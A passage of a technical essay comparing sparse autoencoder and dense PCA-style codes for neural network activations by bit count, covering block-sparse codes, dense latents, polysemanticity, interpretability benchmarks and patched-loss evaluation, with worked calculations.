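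### Compressing weights

Sparse and dense codes can also be compared on a model's weights. The usual low-rank method restricts every column of a weight matrix to one small subspace. *CoSpaDi* instead writes each column as a combination of a few dictionary entries, so different columns can use different subspaces. This helps if the columns form several groups, each with its own few directions.

As with PCA, storing the codebook adds much more per vector for weights than for activations, because a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has only 4,096 columns to spread it over. A dictionary with 1,024 entries would add 1,024 numbers per column, a quarter of the column's original size, before counting any coefficients (own calculation). A sparse code could therefore take more bits than a dense code for weights and still take fewer for activations. If it took fewer bits for weights, that would be evidence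 about how the matrix's columns are arranged, but the activations could still be dense.

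## Do codes between sparse and dense come out shorter?

Some codes are partly sparse and partly dense. A *block-sparse* code selects a few small groups of directions and sends every coordinate within them. A low-rank-plus-sparse code sends a few dense coefficients for every token and encodes the remainder with an SAE. In one vision model, block-sparse codes used fewer bits than codes that select single directions, but the comparison didn't include a purely dense code. Studies of low-rank-plus-sparse codes have mostly examined which latents the low-rank part replaces and the effect of removing it, not how many bits the code uses.

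### Features with more than one dimension

Blocks make sense if some features need several coordinates at once. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) calls such a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they could be independent. The days of the week pass it fairly well because GPT-2 arranges them in a circle, where one coordinate nearly determines the other.

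They found this circle, and similar ones for months and years, by grouping the directions in Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs by similarity. For the days of the week, the two coordinates had at least 0.95 bits of mutual information at every rotation they tried. Encoding the coordinates separately therefore wastes about one bit each time the feature is active (own calculation). Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use their circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

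Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points from a few such shapes, or *manifolds*. *Structuring Sparsity* builds its code on this model. One example uses InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. An SAE uses a separate latent for each narrow range of orientations, whereas a single block of 16 directions stayed active for all orientations. Three periodic patterns accounted for 89% of the block's variance.

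### How a block-sparse code works

The encoder produces b numbers for each of G blocks. The code keeps the k blocks with the largest norms (the lengths of their lists of numbers) and sets the others to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions in the active blocks, as in an SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* tests three versions:

- **Vanilla** learns the encoder and decoder separately.
- **Grassmannian** keeps the directions within each block at right angles and uses the decoder's own directions, with one learned scaling factor, as the encoder.
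- **Group Lasso** penalises the blocks' norms and shrinks every block towards zero, so the number of active blocks varies from token to token.

With b = 1, each block is a single direction and the code is an SAE, except that its latents can be negative.

The researchers first tried all three on artificial data made from 128 known features, half straight lines and half curved shapes, with four active at a time. On average, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in its matching feature. An SAE recovered only 53%, even though the scoring allowed it several latents per feature.

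### Fewer labels to send

A block needs only one label, however many directions it contains. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, the dictionary has 24,576 directions, of which 48 are active. Choosing those 48 individually, as an SAE does, would take about 497 bits (own calculation).

The SAE uses 333 more bits, but it can choose combinations of directions that don't form complete blocks, so its error should be lower. If the residual had equal variance in all 768 directions, using those 333 bits for a dense correction instead could reduce a 20% error to about 11% (own calculation). Choosing single directions therefore saves bits overall only if it lowers the error by more than that.

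Blocks can also waste bits. If each coefficient takes 5 bits, an active block of three takes about 25 bits and an active latent about 15. The block therefore takes fewer bits if the SAE would need at least two latents to represent the same feature, but more if the SAE would need only one (own calculation).

### Estimating the four terms

*Structuring Sparsity* estimates the support, the coefficients, the residual and the dictionary as follows:

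support = log₂ C(G, k)

coefficients = Σ p_g × ½ log₂(σ²_gj/δ), summed over every coordinate j of every block g

residual = Σ ½ log₂(λₐ/δ), summed over the residual's principal components

dictionary / N = ½ × G × b × (d − b) × log₂ N / N

Here p_g is the fraction of tokens on which block g is active, σ²_gj is the variance of its j-th coordinate on those tokens, and λₐ is the variance of the residual along component a. The activations have d dimensions, and N is the number of tokens that share the dictionary. Any term with a variance below δ counts as zero, as in reverse water-filling. For Group Lasso, k is the measured average number of active blocks.

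The dictionary term counts the numbers needed to specify each block's subspace, but not the axes inside it. For 8,192 blocks of three, this comes to about 187 bits per token when spread over a million tokens, and about one bit per token over 250 million (own calculation).

The formula for the coefficients uses only variances, so it treats each block's contents as Gaussian and misses some of the savings that motivated blocks. For example, it gives the same number of bits for points that all lie on a circle as for a Gaussian cloud with the same variances.

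To choose the allowed error, the researchers rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, more and more coarsely, then fed them to linear classifiers trained on the exact activations. Performance on image classification and segmentation (labelling each region of an image) hardly fell until the error exceeded about 20% of the variance, but depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only if the error stayed near 10%. The researchers therefore used 20% as the main setting and also tested 10%, 5% and 1%.

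This ties the error to a practical use, which is better than picking a round number. But rounding errors and SAE errors fall in different directions, so a task that tolerates a 20% error of one kind may not tolerate the same amount of the other.

### The DINOv3 sweep

The researchers trained 288 codes, 96 for each version, on the 768-dimensional activations from the final layer of a DINOv3 model. Blocks had 1 to 32 dimensions, dictionaries had 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and 8 to 64 blocks were active at once. They left out the largest combinations.

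Adding blocks, activating more of them or making them larger always improved reconstruction, so reconstruction couldn't identify a best block size, but description length could. At 20% error, the Grassmannian code was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and it was shorter than the single-direction code at every dictionary width and number of active blocks. The best block size fell somewhat as the dictionary widened.

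The other versions gave less clear results. Vanilla did best with blocks of one to three dimensions, so in some settings a single direction was best. Group Lasso tolerated the largest blocks but left larger residuals. The researchers warn that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, so they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

The curves show that the added coordinates reduce the residual by more bits than they take to encode, at least up to about three dimensions. The 333 bits saved on the support don't directly explain these results, because each curve in the sweep keeps G and k fixed while the blocks grow. Each curve therefore compares 16 active blocks with 16 active latents, not 48, and either set takes 164 bits to identify.

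This is still evidence against the Grassmannian version's single directions. Every single-direction code in the sweep was longer than a block code with the same G and k, so even the shortest one was longer than some block code. But these single-direction codes use the decoder's directions as their encoder, a restriction that most SAEs don't have. The Vanilla version doesn't have it either, and blocks had a smaller advantage there.

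The researchers also measured how many dimensions the blocks use. The *stable rank*, which compares a block's overall variation with the variation along its strongest direction, levelled off at around three, even in blocks with 16 dimensions. They conclude that DINOv3's features have about three dimensions on average. The *effective rank*, which gives more weight to weaker directions, was about 60% to 66% of the maximum for Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of 16, or roughly ten dimensions (own calculation). Three may therefore be the number of strong directions in a block rather than the total number it uses.

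These results all come from a vision model. The researchers suspect that simple blocks would be a poor match for language, so we can't assume the results hold for GPT-2.

### The dense code with no active blocks

The same formula also gives the length of a purely dense code. When k = 0, the support and coefficients take no bits, no dictionary is needed, and the residual is the whole activation. The total is then Σ ½ log₂(λₐ/δ) over the spectrum of the activations, which is the Gaussian bound. *Structuring Sparsity* starts its sweep at eight active blocks and doesn't report the result for zero. This baseline would be easy to add, since it needs only the covariance of the activations.

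At 20% error, the dense code needs at most 892 bits per token for 768 dimensions. It would need only about 304 if the leading quarter of the components held 90% of the variance. If 16 blocks of three explained 81% of the variance before rounding, the block code would need 164 bits to identify the active blocks and about 144 for the coefficients. That is 308 bits in total, at an error of about 20% (own calculation, excluding the dictionary). The block code could therefore be far shorter than the dense code or no shorter, depending on DINOv3's spectrum.

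The researchers also replaced ½ log₂(λ/δ) in the estimator with ½ log₂(1 + λ/δ), because the smoother formula keeps the best block size from jumping as δ changes. The two formulas agree for directions with a large variance, but the smooth one adds unnecessary bits for weak directions. If a residual has equal variance in every direction and already meets the 20% target, water-filling adds no bits, but the smooth formula adds 384 bits per token, enough to reduce the error to 10%. Shrinking the residual from 20% to 15% would then appear to save 74 bits, although neither residual needs correction to meet the target (own calculation).

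This probably favors larger blocks, because they leave smaller residuals. But it is unlikely to explain the whole result, since blocks also did better at the stricter error levels, where more of the residual exceeds δ and the two formulas agree more closely.

### Blocks can split features too

If each feature fits in one block, the sender needs one label for it. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found that features often don't. They trained Grassmannian codes on artificial data like that described above, with 256 three-dimensional blocks for 128 features. This setting should have been ideal, because every feature could have had its own block.

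The blocks recovered 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for an SAE of the same size. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to 65%, or to 59% when some features in the data tended to occur together. The blocks still recovered 77% on those data.

But some features were split across two blocks, and which ones depended on the random starting point. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so none was inherently too complex. Changing the number of blocks didn't reduce the splitting. Allowing more active blocks increased it, and with eight active instead of four, every feature was split.

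The two blocks usually ended up nearly at right angles, each covering different directions of the same feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that both blocks start to learn the feature at about the same time, and training then reinforces the differences between them. They admit they don't fully understand why.

With 16 of 8,192 blocks active, a second block for the same feature adds about 9 bits for its label (own calculation), plus the bits for its coordinates. If the limit on active blocks keeps the second block off, its part of the feature goes into the residual, which also makes the code longer than necessary.

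Their remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, stops overlapping blocks from being active together. Only the block with the larger norm stays on, and if the overlap grows large enough, the block that has won more of these comparisons keeps the feature permanently. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on the data with correlated features.

They also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, which should suit features of different sizes. A good assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but none of the four training methods found one. Once a feature had settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time. With blocks of equal size, up to three unrelated lines sometimes shared one block.

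Splitting occurred with real activations as well as artificial data. In codes for DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model, most features were spread over more than one block, so Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove several blocks at once to affect a feature. The DINOv3 sweep used plain Top-K for the Grassmannian code, so better training might shorten that code's descriptions further.

### A low-rank path beside the SAE

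Blocks suit features that are occasionally active but need several coordinates. They help little with quantities present on almost every token. To handle these, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a small linear path alongside an SAE (*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*). The path compresses each activation to 24 numbers and expands them again, and the SAE reconstructs what the path leaves out. Delisle and Tan's bypass SAE is similar, but its path carries only the first principal component.

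Adding the path to two common SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B reduced the number of dense latents (those active on a large share of tokens) by up to 84%. SAEs with the path also did better than those without it, at the same number of active latents, on tests of whether a few latents capture a known concept.

But that comparison leaves out the path's 24 coefficients, which add 192 bits per token at 8 bits each. Those bits could encode about 13 more active latents in an SAE with 64 of 16,384 active (own calculation). In a fair test, the plain SAE would have those extra latents.

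The 24 directions the path learned were nearly the same as the top 24 principal components, but removing them raised the model's prediction loss 7.5-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for the principal components. Removing the 787 SAE latents most closely aligned with the path raised it only 2.9-fold. The accuracy of a classifier that identified the topic of exam questions fell from 98.7% to chance when Deng and colleagues removed the path, but hardly changed when they removed 2,048 latents related to the topics.

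They take this as evidence that an ordinary SAE repeats the same dense information across many latents. If so, it uses more bits than necessary. But the size of the loss increase is hard to interpret. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing has a loss of about 12.5 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). If the model's normal loss is above 1.7 nats, a 7.5-fold increase makes it worse than uniform guessing (own calculation). Removing the path therefore probably both removes information and disrupts the network. The path includes some *outlier dimensions*, coordinates with unusually large values, and later layers may depend on these to keep their inputs at a normal scale.

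### Are dense latents real features?

In Gemma 2 2B, dense latents reflect something in the activations themselves and aren't only a side effect of training, which makes a low-rank path more useful. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counting a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the dense latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser latents didn't have this effect.

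Some of the dense latents have recognizable roles. Several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to nearly every prediction. One pair tracks how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is, and removing the pair changes that uncertainty. Others in the last layer promote or suppress words that begin with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some of them are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

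Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Ordinary SAE latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent both directions along a line, while a dense code needs only one signed coefficient.

Few dense latents had much of their length in the top five principal components, apart from one pair along the first. This fits only loosely with Deng and colleagues' finding that the low-rank path resembles the top 24 components. The dense latents that the path replaces may depend mostly on components after the fifth, or the two sets of SAEs may differ.

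### When does a feature belong in the dense part?

With B bits for each value, a latent active on a share p of tokens takes h(p) + pB bits per token, where h(p) is its on/off entropy. A dense coefficient takes B bits on every token, so it is cheaper when

h(p) > (1 − p) × B

The threshold depends on the precision of the values and on how the sender identifies the active latents (own calculation):

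| Code for the active latents | Bits per value | Dense coefficient is cheaper if active on more than |
|---|---|---|
| Uses each latent's own frequency | 7 | 98% of tokens |
| Uses each latent's own frequency | 5 | 92% |
| Uses each latent's own frequency | 3 | 71% |
| Uses each latent's own frequency | 2 | 50% |
| Treats all latents as equally common | 7 | 45% |

The last row uses the GPT-2 SAE, where each additional active latent adds about 16 bits. This code gives common and rare latents labels of the same length, so frequent activity takes many bits to encode.

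A dense coefficient that replaces a pair of opposite latents needs an extra bit for the sign, while the SAE needs two on/off messages. With 7-bit values and frequency-based coding, the dense coefficient takes fewer bits when one or the other latent is active on more than about 86% of tokens (own calculation).

A latent active on 10% of tokens is dense by Sun and colleagues' definition, but at 7 bits per value it takes only 1.2 bits per token. Sending it as a dense coefficient would take almost six times as many. These figures assume that nothing worth sending remains when the latent is off. But a latent that tracks position may switch off because its value falls below a threshold, which leaves the rest of the signal in the residual. A dense coefficient would capture that part too, so it could be worthwhile even for a latent active less often than the table suggests.

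A low-rank path can also save bits by replacing many latents with fewer coefficients. Suppose 90 dense latents are each active on 20% of tokens. With frequency-based coding, they take 191 bits per token, about the same as the 192 bits for Deng and colleagues' path. If the code instead treats all latents as equally common, they take about 280 bits, and the path saves nearly a third (own calculation).

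Sun and colleagues' figures imply about 105 dense latents in one SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Replacing 84% of them would remove 88 latents, so with frequency-based coding the path would save about as many bits as it adds (own calculation, again assuming 20% activity). The middle layers have fewer dense latents, so at layer 12 the path would probably also have to reduce the residual to shorten the code.

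## Is the shorter code easier to interpret, and does it keep what the network uses?

Researchers train SAEs to find parts that a person can understand and that the network uses, rather than to save bits. A short code could lack both properties. The shortest description so far is the text itself, with GPT-2 as the decoder. It takes 15.6 bits per activation and is enough to recompute every activation, but it doesn't divide any of them into parts.

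### Understanding each part alone

Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude codes like that one by requiring independent additivity. If zᵢ is the part of the code that comes from latent i, and e(z) is the explanation of z, the requirement is

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

A person who understands each latent alone then understands any combination of them. Otherwise, they would also have to study how latents interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs (own calculation).

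Ayonrinde and colleagues say that any linear decoder satisfies the requirement, because each latent adds its own vector to the reconstruction. GPT-2 used as a decoder does not satisfy it, because the effect of one word on an activation depends on the other words.

But PCA also has a linear decoder, so it passes too, and in some ways more cleanly than an SAE. Principal components are at right angles, so each one contributes separately to the squared length. Two active SAE latents of strength 1 whose directions have a cosine of 0.5 give a squared length of 3 instead of 2, so their contributions can't be separated this way (own calculation).

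Ayonrinde and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about dense codes. They describe dense activations as too entangled to interpret, yet in their GPT-2 example they count sending all 768 numbers as a code that satisfies independent additivity. Both statements can be true if "explanation" means a vector in one and a description in words in the other. Vectors add up in any linear code, but descriptions in words add up only if each coefficient means something without the others.

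The pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, whose five feature directions are 72 degrees apart, shows how PCA can fail in the second sense. If one axis runs along the first feature, a value of 0.31 on that axis could mean that either the second or the fifth feature is on. You can only tell which from the other axis, where the value is 0.95 or −0.95 (own calculation). A dictionary with five latents doesn't have this problem. But the argument depends on the assumption that activations are built from more features than dimensions, so it can't be evidence that they are.

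A linear decoder doesn't guarantee readable latents in an SAE either. For example, in Delisle and Tan's SAEs, a group of latents rebuilds the first principal component (PC1). The parts of these latents that lie outside PC1 cancel one another, so removing one latent leaves the others' parts uncancelled and causes damage that can't be predicted from that latent alone. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part outside PC1 from each of the 50 most important latents, and this caused 88% to 100% of the damage that removing the whole latent did.

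These latents are also hard to describe. Delisle and Tan ran a description test like the one Cunningham and colleagues used, in which a score of 0.5 is chance. GPT-2's 100 most important latents scored 0.47, and those of the bypass SAE scored 0.73. When the two language models in the test swapped roles, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.67 to 0.72.

This difference barely affects the bit count, because the bypass adds one coefficient per token. In another experiment on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the latents. L0 stayed at about 64 and the error at about 14%, so the simple bit formula gives almost the same total with or without the penalty. But the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in a separately trained SAE rose from 6% to 95%, which means that the penalty made the most important latents depend much less on the random starting point.

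### What one concept per latent costs

If short codes and readable codes differ, how many extra bits does readability take? Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello study a version of this question in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They assume that every activation is a sum of concept directions, each either on or off. A latent is *polysemantic* if it mixes several concepts. They score it as

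1 − (highest squared cosine between the latent's direction and any concept's direction)

and average the scores over the dictionary. A latent that points exactly along one concept scores 0, and one halfway between two concepts at right angles scores 0.5. Their rate is L0, so the results are not about bits.

Their most general result is that requiring less polysemanticity never lowers the rate needed for a given error, or the error achievable at a given rate, and can raise either. The proof needs no assumptions about the concepts. A stricter requirement leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set can't beat the best of the larger set that contains it. The same reasoning works if the rate is measured in bits. It would also work for any other requirement, even an arbitrary one, so the theorem doesn't show that readability raises the rate or the error by much.

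To put a number on the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that the concept directions are at right angles and have length 1, and that latents add concepts at full strength or not at all. For an SAE with one concept per latent that never reports an absent concept,

rate + distortion = average number of active concepts

Each active concept either has an active latent, which adds 1 to L0, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error. A latent that combines two concepts can do better, because it adds 1 to L0 but removes 2 from the squared error.

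Suppose concept A occurs alone on 2% of tokens, B alone on 2%, and both together on 8%. A third concept, C, occurs on another 20%, never with A or B. The average number of active concepts is 0.40. The table compares dictionaries of different sizes (own calculation, using their model):

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | On/off bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| B; C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| A and B together; C | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.12 |
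| A; B; C | 0.40 | 0 | 1.66 |
| A alone; B alone; A and B together; C | 0.32 | 0 | 1.41 |

When the dictionary has room for only two latents, using a combined latent reduces L0, error and the number of bits. With three latents, each concept can have its own latent with no error, but the code in the last row is just as accurate and uses fewer bits. So choosing the shortest code can lead to combined latents even when the dictionary has room for separate ones, if the concepts occur together often enough.

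Giving each concept its own latent can raise L0 but lower the number of bits. In the earlier feature-splitting example with independent features, a combined latent lowered L0 but took more bits. Mencattini and colleagues, who measure the rate by L0, argue that how often concepts occur together matters, not whether they are correlated. That follows for L0, but correlation also matters when latents are coded separately and the rate is measured in bits.

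Combining concepts also may not make a latent unreadable. A latent for "black cat" is easy to understand, but it would get the same score of 0.5 as a latent for two unrelated concepts.

The identity assumes right angles, which limits what it can show about superposition, since directions at right angles can't outnumber the dimensions. But Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, adding a penalty for polysemanticity. Stronger limits on polysemanticity came with a higher L0 or a larger error, as predicted, though the identity doesn't have to hold exactly in this setting.

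### Can existing scores measure readability?

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers score SAEs indirectly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) ran eight kinds of test on more than 200 SAEs. Better reconstruction at a given L0 didn't reliably predict better results on other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality, reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the best designs but did best on several tests of whether latents match and separate concepts. Some of the contributors explored a test based on description length, but it isn't among the eight, so the suite doesn't show how readability varies with the number of bits.

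Mencattini and colleagues used their theorem to check these scores. They compared pairs of SAEs in which one had no higher L0 or error than the other, and was lower on at least one of the two. They argue that a good measure should rate that SAE as at least as polysemantic as the other. Random scores would break this rule half the time. For TopK SAEs on a Gemma model, automated interpretability, a description test like Delisle and Tan's, broke it in 89% of pairs. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a labelled concept, broke it in 35%. For ReLU SAEs the figures were 99% and 71%.

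This is weaker evidence against automated interpretability than it appears. The theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible within each budget, and ordinary training doesn't optimize for that. A poorly trained SAE can have a higher L0, a larger error and worse latents, and a score that correctly rated those latents as worse would break the rule. Dictionary width may also matter. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries generally improved both reconstruction and automated interpretability, so any pairs of different widths would tend to count against the score. Mencattini and colleagues present the check as a necessary condition, not a full validation.

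Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the scores in other ways, by repeating each one with different random seeds, following it during training, and, where possible, comparing it with the ground truth on artificial data. Two scores based on deleting latents did badly. With 500 latents deleted, both fell as training went on, as if training made the SAE worse. The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five. Automated interpretability varied by only about 0.5% between seeds, but Chanin couldn't check it against artificial data, because that data contains no text to describe.

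Both audits support sparse probing, but neither validates automated interpretability, so a claim that one code is more readable per bit than another would currently depend mostly on probing. Probing covers only concepts that someone has labelled.

### Small errors that the network notices

Squared error depends only on the size of an error, but errors in some directions affect the network's output more than equally large errors in others. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a layer and its SAE as solving different compression problems, because the layer has to preserve the information needed for the task and the SAE has to preserve the activation's numerical values.

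Let δ be the reconstruction minus the original activation, and let g be the gradient of the model's loss, which gives the loss's slope in each direction. For a small error,

change in loss ≈ g · δ

If the slope of the loss is 0.01 in one direction and 0.5 in another, an error of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.001 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. The squared error is the same in both, but the second increase is 50 times as large (own calculation).

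Errors can also lower the loss. If they are as likely to lower it as to raise it, the first-order changes cancel on average, and the remaining increase comes from the curvature of the loss. For small errors, this increase is roughly ½ Σ hᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the mean squared error in direction i and hᵢ is the curvature in that direction. This is a weighted squared error, so reverse water-filling still works after multiplying each variance by its weight.

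Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a curvature of 1, and another has a variance of 1 and a curvature of 400. The table shows two ways to spend the same 3.32 bits (own calculation):

| Bits chosen to minimize | Bits in each direction | Error in each direction | FVU | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.32 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2% | 401 |
| Damage to the loss | 1.16 and 2.16 | 20 and 0.05 | 20% | 40 |

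The code with ten times the FVU disrupts the network a tenth as much. Real sensitivities may be much less uneven, but FVU alone doesn't measure them.

Patched loss measures the damage directly. These are some of Delisle and Tan's results for standard SAEs with 64 active latents:

| Model | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Increase in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
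| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Gemma has by far the highest FVU of these models but the smallest increase in loss. Across all nine models tested, the rank correlation between FVU and the increase in loss is −0.08, and only 0.15 when PC1 is left out (own calculation).

Squared error works better for comparisons within one model, which are more relevant here. The bypass lowered both the error outside PC1 and the patched loss in every model, though by different proportions. In GPT-2 the error fell by 2% and the increase in loss by 8%. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and the increase in loss when they changed only the size of the SAE and kept L0 fixed. Squared error is therefore a reasonable way to compare similar SAEs, but neither result shows that it compares an SAE fairly with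 PCA, since their errors may fall in quite different directions.

### The Pythia log

A research log from February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, shows that an SAE can have a lower FVU and still raise the model's loss more, and also how easily an experiment can mislead. Its main sweep compared TopK SAEs, each trained on 10 million tokens, on two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In the middle layers, with eight active latents, the FVU was 19% for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one, but patching in the reconstruction raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger model's by 76%.

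The larger model's activations had about 18 times the variance, so a larger absolute error was a smaller fraction of it. From the log's figures, the leading principal component (PC1) held between 85% and 92% of that variance, so if the SAE reconstructed PC1 perfectly, it still missed between a quarter and a half of the rest (own calculation). The PC1 problem therefore again explains much of the apparent contradiction, even if the network isn't unusually sensitive to small errors.

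The same pattern appeared at all six sparsity levels in the middle layers, with a better FVU and a worse patched loss for the larger model. But the differences were small from 32 active latents upward, and there was only one SAE per setting. A follow-up trained the SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens instead of 10 million:

| Training tokens | Increase in loss, 70M model | Increase in loss, 410M model |
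|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| 100 million | 10.2% | 8.0% |

The order reversed, so the original result at this sparsity was at least partly due to undertraining. With eight active latents, training on 50 million tokens cut the smaller model's increase from 66% to 33%, but the log has no matching run for the larger model, so the headline comparison is still unresolved.

### Drawing the bits curve with patched loss

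Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure already allows patched loss as the error limit. Applying it to both kinds of code would take four steps:

1. Build SAEs with several widths and sparsities, and PCA codes with several water levels.
2. Round the coefficients, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network on them.
3. Record the increase in loss in nats, along with the full bit count.
4. Plot bits against the increase in loss, and compare the two curves at the same increase.

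The raw increase in loss is a better axis than the popular *loss recovered* score, which is the fraction of the loss caused by deleting the activation that the reconstruction avoids. Deleting an activation raises the loss so much that almost any reasonable code scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet the patched model's loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

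The Gaussian bound guarantees only a squared error, so finding how a dense code affects the network's loss requires running the code through the network. Delisle and Tan report only the squared error of their PCA codes. The Pythia log includes estimates of bits per token for its SAEs and a suggestion to plot them against the change in behavior, but it has no PCA code, so that curve is missing for dense codes on these models.

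The ranking could easily change if SAE and PCA errors of the same size do different amounts of damage. In the equal-variance GPT-2 example, the SAE's advantage at 7% error was 371 bits. If damage is proportional to squared error, the dense code needs another 384 bits to halve the damage. The SAE's lead would therefore roughly double if its errors did half as much damage as PCA's, and disappear if they did twice as much (own calculation). A factor of two is plausible, because errors of equal size differed in their effects by a factor of at least 2.9 in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' tests on image tokens.

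The comparison could shift in either direction. Water-filling gives no bits to low-variance components, so PCA would discard a rare feature that matters a lot on the few tokens where it appears. An SAE can give that feature its own latent. But learning a feature that is both rare and weak barely reduces squared error, so SAE training may miss it, and the SAE's errors may disturb directions that later layers use.

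Dense codes can also be optimized for the model's loss. Sakr and Khailany (2024), in *ESPACE*, project activations onto a fixed set of directions and derive several ways to choose them. Some minimize the error in the activation, and others minimize the error in the layer's output or the effect on the loss. Sakr and Khailany shrank a 22-billion-parameter GPT-3 model by about half with a slight loss of accuracy. But they retrained the model's weights to suit the projection, so the result doesn't show how much PCA would degrade an unmodified network. A fair comparison of sparse and dense codes would optimize both for the loss, or neither.

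One study favored PCA on a different behavioral test. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested whether pushing activations along a dictionary's directions changed the model's behavior as intended. All 15 sparse dictionaries beat random directions, but PCA beat the best of them, and a dictionary's FVU didn't predict how well it steered the model. The test covered one target in one astronomy model, and steering a network is a different task from preserving its loss.

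Patched loss shouldn't entirely replace squared error. Many different activations can lead to the same prediction, so a code judged only on patched loss could score well with a reconstruction that doesn't resemble the original activation. Average loss also gives little weight to behavior that is rare in the test text. Reporting both errors at each bit count would show whether a code is short because it describes the activation well or because it leaves out information that the test doesn't measure.

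## Would a shorter sparse code confirm the superposition hypothesis?

Not on its own. A sparse code can win on activations without superposition, and it can lose on activations that are full of it. The argument from a shorter code to superposition has five steps:

1. At the same error, the sparse code takes fewer bits than the Gaussian bound.
2. The activations therefore have structure that their covariance misses.
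3. That structure consists of directions that are active on only a few tokens.
4. There are more of these directions than dimensions.
5. The network has learned to represent something with them, and isn't just passing on patterns in its input.

A bit count can establish the first step, and the second follows from it mathematically. Each of the other three needs its own evidence.

### Superposition can hold while the dense code wins

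If each GPT-2 activation were a sum of 150 features from a list of 25,000, identifying those features would take 1,318 bits per token, and storing their coefficients at 7 bits each would take another 1,050. The total of 2,368 bits is far above the Gaussian bound of 1,473 bits at 7% error (own calculation).

That comparison is a little unfair to the sparse code, because 7-bit coefficients are more precise than a 7% error requires. The next table rounds the coefficients only as finely as each error level needs (own calculation, assuming that the sender knows the true dictionary and that the activations vary equally in every direction):

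| Allowed error | Sparse code, 150 active features | Gaussian bound |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,606 | 1,473 |
| 1% | 1,816 | 2,551 |
| 0.1% | 2,065 | 3,827 |

The dense code is still shorter at 7% error, but not below about 5%. Halving the error adds half a bit per number sent, which is 384 bits for the dense code and 75 for the sparse one. With the true dictionary, the sparse code therefore eventually becomes shorter as the error falls, provided fewer features are active than there are dimensions. Real SAEs seldom reach that point, because correcting the residual they leave takes a dense code.

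In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial activations with known features. Each activation was the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, in a space of 100 dimensions. Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of those three closely matched only 3 of the 3,200.

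Listing 20 active latents out of 3,200 takes 172 bits. A dense code reaches the same 33% error with about 80 bits in total, so these SAEs need more than twice as many bits on data made entirely of superposed features. With the true dictionary, a sparse code would take about 238 bits at 1% error, compared with 332 for a dense code (own calculation). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so it was possible for an SAE to find them in this data. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real networks, TopK found 43% of the directions and the other designs found 7% to 9%.

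### An SAE can lose because its dictionary is wrong

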